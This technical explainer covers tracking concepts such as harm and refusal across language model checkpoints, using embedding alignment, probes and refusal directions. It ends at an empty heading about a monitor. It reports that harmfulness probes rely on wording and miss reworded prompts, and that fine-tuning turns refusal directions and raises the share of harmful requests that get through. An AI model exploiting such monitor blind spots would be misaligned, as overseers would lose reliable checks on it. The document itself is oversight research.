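# Aligning representation spaces across model checkpoints to track value concepts

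## Checkpoints, representation spaces and the problem of comparing them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and developers save copies of these weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers) that represent ideas such as harm or honesty in some form. To find out whether training has changed how the model represents such an idea, researchers can compare the vectors of an early checkpoint with those of a late one. Whether this comparison is meaningful depends on how the two checkpoints were produced.

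The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state or activation, for every token position. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that a hidden state can draw on earlier positions in the prompt but not on later ones, and that the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. The hidden state for "harm" therefore differs from one sentence to the next, whereas word embeddings, an older and simpler technique, give each word the same vector in every sentence. A checkpoint's representation space is the space in which its vectors at a given layer lie. It may have 200 or 300 dimensions for word embeddings and around 4,000 for the hidden states of a mid-sized language model.

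The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. In a good word embedding, "harm" has a high cosine similarity with "injury" and a low one with "teaspoon".

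Checkpoints come from every phase of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, as with OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open model families that Laubrock used.

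Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid harmful answers, and each round of training uses the previous checkpoint's judgements of which answers are harmful. After five rounds, the model flags half as many answers as it did at the start. The answers may have improved. The model may have kept the same concept of harm but flag fewer of the answers it represents as harmful. Or the concept may have narrowed to physical injury, so that humiliation and fraud no longer count. The word "harm" looks the same in every transcript, so an overseer who wants to know what happened takes the vector for "harm" from the first checkpoint and from the fifth, and finds that the cosine between them is 0.4. It is unclear whether that is a large change, and the cosine would be meaningless if the vectors came from models trained separately.

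### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

In a two-dimensional space where "harm" has the vector (1, 0) and "injury" has (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8. Rotating the whole space by a quarter turn moves "harm" to (0, 1) and "injury" to (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two words is still 0.8, but the cosine between the old and new vectors for "harm" is 0, as if the two vectors were unrelated. In any number of dimensions, a rotation or reflection is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, so (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v, and all lengths and angles within the space stay the same.

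The skip-gram method, a common way to make word embeddings, gives each word a word vector and a context vector. It estimates how likely one word is to appear near another from the dot product of one word's word vector and the other's context vector. Rotating both sets of vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the orientation depends on the random starting values. Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, pointed out that two models trained on exactly the same data can give words the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates.

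Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have a similar freedom. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on running models at low numerical precision, relies on a theorem that one can rotate the hidden states passed between a transformer's blocks without changing its output, if one builds the opposite rotation into the weights that read them. This works because the normalisation step between blocks (RMSNorm) divides each vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. Every such model therefore has infinitely many equivalents that produce the same outputs with different weights and hidden states.

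Details of the normalisation narrow this freedom. RMSNorm normally multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and the theorem requires folding those gains into neighbouring weights first. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains stay in place and differ from one another, the only rotations and reflections left are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm, an alternative normalisation, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction; *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite such a model before rotating it. Even with these restrictions, shuffling 4,000 coordinates is enough to make the overseer's cosine useless. Independently trained models also differ in what they have learned, so even the best rotation will not make their spaces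 coincide.

### Checkpoints of shared lineage

Checkpoints with a shared lineage, meaning those trained onward from the same starting weights, are much easier to compare. The orientation of their representation spaces was chosen at random only once, before pre-training began. Fine-tuning then moves the weights in small steps, and each layer has already learned to use the coordinates that the layer below it supplies. If an update rotated the output of layer 10 but left layer 11 unchanged, the model would produce nonsense and training would counteract the rotation. A matching rotation of both layers would do no damage, but nothing in training rewards it.

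Laubrock's experiments give direct evidence that a base model and its fine-tuned version share a coordinate system. He joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, in both directions, and passed the hidden states across without converting them. Every hybrid wrote fluent text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2. The upper layers could not have done this if the vectors they received had been oriented differently from those they were trained on. The hybrids are better evidence about coordinates than the very high similarity scores the paper also reports for the two models' representations of the texts, because those scores come from CKA, a measure that ignores rotation, and would have been just as high if the whole space had rotated.

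*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) provides similar evidence. The late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, still pushed strongly towards the fine-tuned model's answers when their input came from the base model. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) examined the weights and found that post-training scaled the main singular values of the weight matrices (how strongly a matrix amplifies its principal directions) by nearly the same factor. The singular values of two base models with the same architecture but different pre-training data were not related in this way. This is consistent with post-training modestly reworking what was already in the model, but a pattern in the weights does not establish where hidden states lie.

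A post-trained model can inherit its base model's coordinate system and still represent a concept along a different direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) extracted a direction for refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, from a base model and from its post-trained versions. The cosine between them was very low, and the base model's direction had only limited effect when the researchers used it to steer the later models. Because these models share a coordinate system, the low cosine probably reflects a real change in the refusal direction rather than the arbitrary difference in orientation expected between unrelated models. The weak steering effect supports this reading.

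Some researchers compare checkpoints by subtracting their hidden states directly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) takes the hidden states h_a and h_b of two checkpoints and reports ‖h_b − h_a‖ as a percentage of ‖h_a‖ at an early, a middle and a late layer. It does not first align the spaces by fitting a map from one to the other. Skipping alignment is defensible when the checkpoints share a lineage, but the choice affects the result.

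Suppose a round of training rotates the vectors for a large group of concepts, including harm, by 30 degrees. Without alignment, the cosine between the old and new "harm" vectors is 0.87. Aligning the checkpoints with a rotation fitted to that same group of concepts undoes the change and returns the cosine to 1. Which figure is right depends on the later layers. If they have rotated to match, the model uses the concept as before, and 0.87 wrongly suggests a change. If they haven't, the model now processes "harm" differently, and the alignment has hidden this.

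### The same problem with decades of text

Computational linguists met this difficulty before anyone was comparing the checkpoints of chat assistants. To study how words change meaning, they train embeddings on texts from different years or decades and compare a word's vectors across them. These are diachronic embeddings. (The terminology is loose: Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018), in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, also found "temporal" and "dynamic" embeddings in use.)

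One early solution was to start each model's training from the previous model's vectors. Kim, Chiu and colleagues (2014) did this in *Temporal Analysis of Language through Neural Language Models*, sampling 10 million five-word sequences of English fiction for each year from 1850 to 2009. This let them compare years directly by cosine. The cosine between a word's 1900 and 2009 vectors was 0.93 for "by", 0.44 for "cell" and 0.41 for "gay". They also noted that a word that drops out of use keeps its old vector and so looks perfectly stable. A high cosine between checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that a concept is stable, because the training data may hardly have included the concept.

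The other solution is to train each period from a random start and align the results afterwards. Kulkarni and colleagues mapped every period into the coordinates of the earliest one, fitting a separate linear map for each word from its nearest neighbours. The method assumes that most words kept their meaning, since otherwise the map would lack stable reference points. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, fitted one rotation to the whole vocabulary using orthogonal Procrustes, and applied the method to six historical collections in four languages. Alignment and year-on-year training are still the main strategies that *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English online, considers for its own data.

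Applying these methods to checkpoints is an adaptation. Historical work uses embeddings to measure changes in texts, whereas a researcher comparing checkpoints can give both models identical prompts, so that only the model changes. This removes one source of confusion, the shifting mix of books from decade to decade. It also means that the methods' success on two centuries of novels does not show that they work on hidden states.

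### What a measure cannot see

An invariance of a measure is a transformation of the vectors that leaves its score unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define this formally in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The matrices R and R′ hold the two models' hidden states for N inputs, and a measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for every φ and φ′ in the group. Three groups matter most here. The last column of the table uses the classification from this survey, with plain cosine added. CKA, SVCCA and canonical correlation are scores for whole spaces, and neighbour overlap is the share of nearest neighbours that two spaces have in common.

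| Transformation | Angles between vectors | Distances between vectors | Measures that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Unchanged | Unchanged | Procrustes distance, neighbour overlap, CKA, SVCCA, canonical correlation |
| Uniform scaling (every vector times the same positive number) | Unchanged | All multiplied by that number | Plain cosine, neighbour overlap, CKA, SVCCA, canonical correlation |
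| Any invertible linear map | Generally changed | Generally changed | Canonical correlation |

A similarity measure misses any change to which it is invariant. Suppose training squeezes the space so that the difference between cruelty and bluntness shrinks to a thousandth of its former size. This is an invertible linear map, since stretching the space would reverse it, so canonical correlation would still give a perfect score. Some researchers defend this invariance because the next layer could undo the squeeze. But the next layer might not do so, and the overseer hopes to catch a model that no longer distinguishes cruelty from bluntness.

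The invariances a measure should have depend on its purpose. A measure that compares two independently trained models has to ignore rotation, or its result will reflect only their random starting values. But orientation carries information when the checkpoints share a lineage, and a measure that ignores rotation discards that information.

### Three things called drift

Writers use "drift" for several kinds of change. Usage drift is a change in how people or machines use a word in text. Kim and colleagues measured it in novels, and *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) applies the same family of methods to text that AI agents write to one another. Representational drift is a change in where a concept's vector lies inside a model. Behavioural drift is a change in what the model says and does. *Value Drifts* (2025) studies behavioural drift by tracking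 the stances models take during post-training. It finds that supervised fine-tuning largely sets these stances, while preference optimisation on widely used datasets changes them little.

The overseer's question about "harm" concerns behaviour, but a cosine between checkpoints measures position. It is easy to measure a change in position and report it as a change in behaviour, though the two may not change together. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. In OLMo 2, the representations of the texts hardly changed during supervised fine-tuning, but the answers did. On summaries of textbook chapters, the model's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50, where zero means guessing and a negative score means tending to get the two backwards.

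## Turning a value concept into a vector at each checkpoint

To compare "harm" at two checkpoints, the overseer has to derive a vector for it from the model at each one. The overseer can look up the word in the model's embedding matrices, average the word's hidden states across real sentences, subtract the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, or train a small classifier to separate the two sets of prompts and use its weights. These vectors capture different things, and the same round of training can change one without changing another.

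### The word's row in the embedding matrix

A model's input embedding matrix has one row for each token, and these rows are the vectors that enter the first layer. The output matrix also has a row for each token, and the dot product of that row with the final hidden state gives the token's score as the next word. Extraction is a lookup and needs no prompts. The input row for "harm" carries what the model associates with the word before any context arrives. The output row is the direction in which a hidden state has to point for the model to write "harm". (Some models use a single matrix for both.)

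These rows are the closest equivalent to the word embeddings used in historical linguistics, but light fine-tuning may change them little or not at all. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices inside the layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, compares a LoRA run with full fine-tuning and reports that LoRA left the embedding and output matrices bit-for-bit identical to the base model's. The cosine between the old and new rows for "harm" is then exactly 1, however much the layers between the two matrices have changed. Full fine-tuning changed both matrices, but no weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights. For a row of typical length, that keeps the cosine above 0.999.

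The input row also changes only when its token occurs in the training data, apart from small technical effects such as weight decay. Fine-tuning on data that don't contain the word "harm" can therefore change how a model treats poisoning or fraud without changing that word's row. Similarly, an obsolete word kept its old vector in the novels Kim and colleagues studied.

Meanwhile, the deeper layers change in ways that a lookup in the embedding matrix cannot detect. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the CKA score between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average hidden state barely shifted until the final few layers, where it jumped. The paper's measure of weight change covers only the attention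 matrices, so it gives no direct evidence about the embedding rows. *PRISM* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly altered the value and output projections, which determine what an attention layer passes on. In one model, about 6% of these weights changed by more than 1%.

Further training can sometimes change the embeddings substantially. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), post-training changed about 98% of the parameters of Qwen3-14B, and the embeddings accounted for a good part of the shift. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports that the embeddings and output matrix changed more than anything else, as expected when a model learns a language it hardly knew. But when an English-speaking assistant is trained to behave better, a stable embedding row is weak evidence that the concept is stable.

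### Averages and probes

The mean hidden state uses the word in context. The researcher picks N sentences that contain "harm", runs them through checkpoint k and averages the hidden states at the word:

m_k = (1/N) Σᵢ h_k(sᵢ)

Here h_k(sᵢ) is the hidden state at the chosen layer and the position of "harm" in sentence sᵢ. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (Periti and Tahmasebi, 2024) calls such an average a prototype and measures change as one minus the cosine between the prototypes of two periods. The average reflects a word's dominant meaning, and changes in any layer below the chosen one affect it. But it tracks the word "harm" rather than the concept, and a request for an undetectable poison can involve the concept without containing the word.

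A concept direction drops the word and works from examples. With a set H of harmful prompts and a set S of harmless ones, the difference in means is

d_k = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} h_k(x) − (1/|S|) Σ_{x∈S} h_k(x)

The features the two sets share cancel out, leaving everything that distinguishes them, whether or not it relates to harm. If H consists of questions and S of commands, the difference between questions and commands becomes part of the "harm" direction.

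A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b from a hidden state h and labels the prompt harmful if the result is above zero. The weight vector w is another candidate for the concept's vector. It differs from d_k because training gives more weight to the coordinates that separate the sets most reliably. For example, in a space with two uncorrelated coordinates, the harmful mean might exceed the harmless one by 1 on each, while the variance within each set is 1 on the first coordinate and 0.01 on the second. The difference in means is then (1, 1). Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of (1, 100). If the variance on the first coordinate later falls to 0.01 as well, the weights become (100, 100), so the probe's vector turns by 44 degrees although neither mean has moved.

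With 4,000 coordinates and a few hundred prompts, many probe weight vectors separate the training examples perfectly, and technical settings determine which one the researcher gets. The difference in means is therefore safer to compare across checkpoints, although a probe may classify better.

### Layer, position and prompts

The choice of layer can decide the result. Fine-tuning changes the last layers most, so a late layer will usually show more drift than a middle one. Late layers are also a poor place to look for a word's meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) took words that were split into several tokens and tried to recover each whole word from the hidden state at its last token. Recovery worked best in the middle layers and then declined, probably because the later layers are used more for predicting the next token. *TokDrift* (2025) shows a similar pattern for program code. After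 changes to names or spacing, the old and new hidden states were almost completely dissimilar at the input layer, very similar in the middle layers and less similar at the end.

A value term such as "non-maleficence" takes up several tokens, so the researcher has to combine or choose among their hidden states. Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, averaged the tokens' vectors. They used BERT and similar models, which process the context on both sides of a word. In a chat model, the hidden state at "non" contains no information from the tokens that follow, so using the last token's state is usually better than averaging.

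For a whole prompt, researchers often take the hidden state at the last token, which can draw on everything before it. That state also depends on which token comes last. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested how easily an early hidden state can be matched to its own endpoint in the network rather than to the endpoints of other texts. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 36% of the alternatives remained competitive if they ended in the same token, against 6% if they ended in a different one. So if the harmful prompts end in question marks and the harmless ones in full stops, their last-token states will differ because of punctuation. The first token's hidden state is a poor sample of what a word means in the Llama models that *OrthoRank* (2025) examined, because that token plays a special role in them. The hidden states of later tokens grew more similar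 to the first token's with depth, but showed no such trend towards a token in the middle.

A chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, solves the punctuation problem because every prompt then ends in the same marker. But a base model may never have trained on that marker, so a difference between the base and chat models at that position could come from a new understanding of harm or from learning what the marker is for. Leaving the template out at both checkpoints avoids this, but it tests the chat model on an unfamiliar format. It makes sense to check whether the conclusion holds both with and without the template.

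The choice of prompts matters just as much. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and found that their hidden states were similar at matching depths on ordinary web text, but diverged in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. A researcher who measured "harm" only in news articles could miss a change that appears when someone asks the model for help.

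### The mean that all hidden states share

Hidden states of different texts often share a large component, regardless of topic. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 for Pythia. If unrelated prompts in a model already have a cosine of 0.8, the same value between two checkpoints' vectors for "harm" would be weak evidence that the concept had stayed the same.

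The shared mean can hide a large change between checkpoints. Suppose each hidden state is c + x, where c is the shared mean and x is the part specific to the text, orthogonal to c. If c has squared length 4 and x has squared length 1, two unrelated texts have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. If training then changes x to −x, the cosine between the old and new vectors is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, which looks like moderate drift. If we subtract c from both vectors first, the cosine is −1.

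Centring means subtracting this mean, estimated separately for each checkpoint from the same neutral texts. Using the base model's mean for both checkpoints would not remove the jump that Zhao and colleagues saw in the final layers. Embedding rows and mean hidden states need centring, but a difference in means does not, because c cancels in the subtraction. Centring can also remove a real change. If training makes a model represent every prompt as slightly more dangerous, that change is part of the mean and is subtracted with it.

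Cosines from different layers are not directly comparable either, because the shared component varies with depth. Periti and colleagues randomly replaced words in 3,864 separate sentences and used the average resulting distance at each layer as that layer's reference value. A similar method could work across checkpoints, dividing the shift in "harm" by the average shift of randomly chosen words.

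### Words with several senses

In law, "harm" means damage to an interest that the law protects, which may include a lost wage. In medicine it often means injury from a treatment. In a developer's safety policy it labels what the model should not help with. Averaging hidden states across sentences that use the word mixes the three senses. If a third of the sentences use the policy sense and training shifts only that sense's representation, the mean shifts a third as far, and the researcher cannot tell from the mean whether one sense shifted or all three shifted slightly.

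Semantic change research has met the same difficulty and keeps one vector for every use of a word. Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández (2020), in *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations*, collected about 1.3 million BERT vectors for 99 words in American texts from 1910 to 2009. One of their measures is the average pairwise distance between the uses in two periods:

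APD(A, B) = (1/(N_A N_B)) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the vectors of individual uses and d is a distance such as one minus the cosine. Their other approach groups the uses into clusters of similar vectors, which they call usage types, and compares how the uses are spread over the clusters. If p and q are the shares of uses in each cluster at two times, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½(H(p) + H(q))

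where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 when the shares are identical.

Clustering sentences at each checkpoint could show which sense has moved. Given 100 legal, 100 medical and 100 policy sentences, an early checkpoint might put each group in its own cluster, so the share of sentences in each cluster is p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If a later checkpoint places the policy sentences in the medical cluster, the shares become q = (1/3, 2/3, 0) and the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Because the sentences are the same at both checkpoints, the shift must come from the model.

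Periti and Tahmasebi compared these methods on benchmarks in eight languages. Average pairwise distance agreed best with human rankings of how much words had changed, followed by prototypes and then the two clustering methods. The average correlation between pairwise distance and the human rankings was 0.75 with a model trained specifically to compare uses of a word, and 0.45 with ordinary BERT. Clustering is easier to interpret but less reliable, so a researcher might use pairwise distance to detect a change and clusters to form a hypothesis about it. No published study appears to have tried either method on a value term across checkpoints.

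Pairwise distance needs a baseline in that setting. Two identical checkpoints would not score 0, because legal and medical uses of "harm" are far apart even within one model. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) also computes the average distance within each period, and researchers can subtract a similar baseline. More simply, they can compare each sentence's vector at one checkpoint with the same sentence's vector at the other.

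Clustering can find only the senses that a model distinguishes. When Periti and colleagues simulated new meanings by putting random words into existing sentences, BERT's vectors typically formed only two clusters, and the new meanings did not show up as clusters of their own. This is a defect for a historian tracing word meanings, but an overseer would learn something from a checkpoint that no longer separates two senses of "harm", provided the clustering algorithm isn't to blame. A test that Periti, Dubossarsky and Tahmasebi (2024) used in *Dawn of Justice for Semantic Change Detection* could help rule that out. They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether a word meant the same thing in both, chose the cosine distance that best separated the two groups, and tried that threshold on new pairs. They fitted a threshold for each layer because earlier work had often got better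 results from lower layers than from the last.

### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

The most detailed attempt to follow a value concept through training comes from Maruyama and Pace, who published a technical report on the forum LessWrong in 2026. They examined 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from step 0, when the weights are still random, through pre-training and its later phases to the base model and three post-trained versions. Their harmful prompts came from the BeaverTails dataset in seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each category they took up to 1,000 training prompts and computed the difference in means at layer 15, the layer whose direction worked best in the final Instruct model. (They don't specify the token position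 or the chat template in their account of the method.)

They then used each direction as a probe on about 150 unseen prompts per category and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher value than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace reported a score of about 0.9 or more from the earliest checkpoints, including those near random initialisation, and it stayed near its maximum throughout. One would expect the score to start near 0.5 and rise as the model learns.

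A model with random weights has a different random vector for every token, so prompts about killing and stealing land in a different region from prompts about recipes and summaries, even though the model has no concept of harm. Maruyama and Pace concluded that the probe was relying on these lexical cues, and tested this by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. Early scores in some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even at step 0, so the rewriting must have left other cues in place.

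*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same weakness in finished chat models. Its probes scored above 98% on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on new datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27b labelled every request in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, as harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The researchers also made "cleaned" prompts by replacing only the harmful part, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Depending on the model and dataset, the probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. Accuracy returned to between 83% and 100% when the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, because the probes had learned how requests were worded rather than whether they were harmful.

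Maruyama and Pace reused these datasets on their checkpoints. When they compared harmful prompts with their cleaned counterparts, the score began near chance and rose with training, roughly as expected for a learned concept. When they used the rephrased prompts, early scores were high again, because the label could again be predicted from sentence structure.

The directions changed in phases. Cosine similarities between directions from different checkpoints were high within early pre-training, within late pre-training and within post-training, but lower between these periods. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The violence and non-violent crime directions stayed close to a general harm direction, while the privacy direction stayed furthest from it. Part of this arrangement was visible at step 0, before any training, when it can only reflect the texts.

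The directions for all seven categories changed at nearly the same times, which Maruyama and Pace attribute to a reshaping of the whole representation space. This is plausible because the harmless mean moved at those times too. But all seven directions use harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from Alpaca, so each includes the general difference between the two datasets. That difference alone could explain some of the shared change.

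### Checking that the vector is the concept

An untrained checkpoint is the easiest control. If a direction from step 0 already separates the test prompts, a high score later in training is no evidence that the model has learned the concept. Shuffling the labels is another control. Over 20 shuffles, Maruyama and Pace got an average AUROC of 0.51, but the scores varied more at later checkpoints, where a single shuffle could score high by chance.

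Matching vocabulary takes more work, because both the harmful and harmless sets should contain alarming words. The harmless set could include a question about how to kill a Python process, for example. Wang and colleagues' probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of such questions. To test whether a direction generalises across topics, one can build it from six categories and try it on the held-out seventh, with harmless prompts about the same subject. A privacy test would compare a request for a neighbour's medical records with a request for one's own.

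A model may still have the concept even if its probe fails these tests. When Wang and colleagues asked the same kinds of chat model whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96% of them correctly on every dataset. The models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had learned to detect something else.

Steering gives a more direct test because it changes the model's behaviour. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the hidden states of the Instruct model, which normally refused 31% of a mixed set of requests. The earliest directions had scored well as probes, but they tended to produce gibberish and gave no reliable control even after rescaling. Adding the harm direction from checkpoints at about 100,000 training steps or later made the model refuse more, in some cases almost every request, while subtracting it reduced refusals only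 modestly. Maruyama and Pace acknowledge that refusal is an imperfect stand-in for harmfulness.

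## Comparing concept directions in the starting model's coordinates

When checkpoints come from the same starting model, the overseer can skip aligning their representation spaces and measure every later checkpoint in the coordinates of the first. The overseer can either extract the harm direction again at each checkpoint and check whether it has turned, or keep the original direction and check whether the model's hidden states have moved along it. Published studies have applied both methods to language model checkpoints.

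The re-extracted cosine compares d_0, the difference in means at the starting checkpoint, with d_k, the difference in means for the same prompts at checkpoint k:

c_k = d_k·d_0 / (‖d_k‖ ‖d_0‖)

It equals 1 if the direction is unchanged and falls as the direction turns. For the fixed-direction projection, the overseer scales d_0 to length 1 (written d̂_0) and never extracts it again. If h̄_k is the mean hidden state over some set of prompts at checkpoint k, the projection has changed by

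Δs_k = (h̄_k − h̄_0)·d̂_0

A positive value means the hidden states for these prompts have moved towards the harmful side, even if the prompts have nothing to do with harm.

A two-dimensional example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose the mean hidden state at the starting checkpoint is (1, 0) for harmful prompts, (−1, 0) for harmless ones and (0, 0) for neutral ones. The harm direction is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, which is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. If training adds (0.5, 0) to every hidden state, the harmful and harmless means become (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Their difference is still (2, 0), so its cosine with the original direction is 1, but the neutral mean has moved 0.5 along that direction. If training instead moves the harmful mean to (0, 1) and the harmless mean to (0, −1) and leaves the neutral mean alone, the cosine drops to 0, while the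 neutral mean's projection onto the original direction stays at 0.

In the first case, the model represents everything as slightly more harmful but separates harmful from harmless prompts exactly as before. A researcher who only re-extracts directions will miss this shift. In the second case, the model draws the same distinction along a different axis, and the researcher can't detect that change from the neutral prompts.

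Neither the cosine nor the neutral projection detects a loss of separation between harmful and harmless prompts. If the two means shrink to (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), the cosine is still 1 and the neutral projection is still 0, although the model barely separates the two sets. One can detect the loss by projecting the harmful and harmless prompts separately, because the gap between their mean projections falls from 2 to 0.02. One can also check the length of each re-extracted direction relative to the typical length of a hidden state in that layer.

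### How far the refusal direction turns

Refusal is easier to check against behaviour than most value concepts, and several studies have measured cosines for re-extracted refusal directions. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, without intending to weaken the models' safety. They used malicious and benign instructions to re-extract the refusal direction at every layer, at checkpoints over 10 passes through the data.

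The cosine with the original direction fell in all three models, mostly during the first pass. In LLaMA2 and LLaMA3, the direction tended to turn further in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it turned most in the middle layers, though it also turned considerably in the deep ones. Du and colleagues treat an absolute cosine close to 1 as little drift. Taking the absolute value would count a complete reversal as no change, so keeping the sign is safer.

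They suspected that the turning was one reason why fine-tuned models refuse less, and tested this by holding the direction in place. Before training, they recorded the projection z_0 of each training token's hidden state onto the original refusal direction, at every layer. During training they penalised any change in it:

L = L_task + α Σ |z_t − z_0|

L_task is the ordinary training loss, z_t is the projection at training step t, the sum runs over layers and tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts on projections onto a fixed direction, but the researchers judged its effect on the direction by re-extracting it and measuring the cosine. The cosines moved closer to 1, especially in the deeper layers.

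The models also kept more of their safety. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that were not blocked across six test sets, some of which disguised the requests. Du and colleagues counted a request as blocked if the answer contained any phrase from a list of harmless stock phrases.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early on | Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
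|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

These penalties had little effect on reasoning accuracy, which for LLaMA2 was 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and between 66.2% and 67.0% with the penalties. A strong penalty throughout training made the models even safer but reduced their gains in accuracy. The mild penalty hardly helped LLaMA3. Any penalty of this kind keeps the hidden states closer to their starting values, so the improvement does not prove that the change in this particular direction caused the loss of safety.

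The refusal direction also changes when a base model is first trained into an assistant, as the low cosine similarity in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* showed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) summarizes that paper as finding that post-training still preserved the base model's representations of knowledge. If so, the same training can preserve some representations and change others, so researchers should not assume that a finding about refusal also applies to honesty.

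Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the training method affects the refusal direction. They trained each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. They then extracted a refusal direction at each layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each method rotated the direction away from the base model's, and the three methods produced different directions. In all three models, the directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

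The details varied with the architecture. In Gemma, all three directions partly converged again in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine between supervised fine-tuning and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, the direction from training with reasoning stayed apart throughout. The training data also differed somewhat because ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000.

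Similar directions did not guarantee similar behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar directions, but Gemma complied with 44.2% of adversarial harmful prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 3.4% after ORPO. After training with reasoning, it complied with 38.6%. The directions matched behaviour better when Nguyen and colleagues tested Gemma on harmless requests that look dangerous. It refused 36.0% of these after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after ORPO and 0.8% after training with reasoning. Llama and Qwen did not show this pattern.

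### A monitor with seven fixed directions

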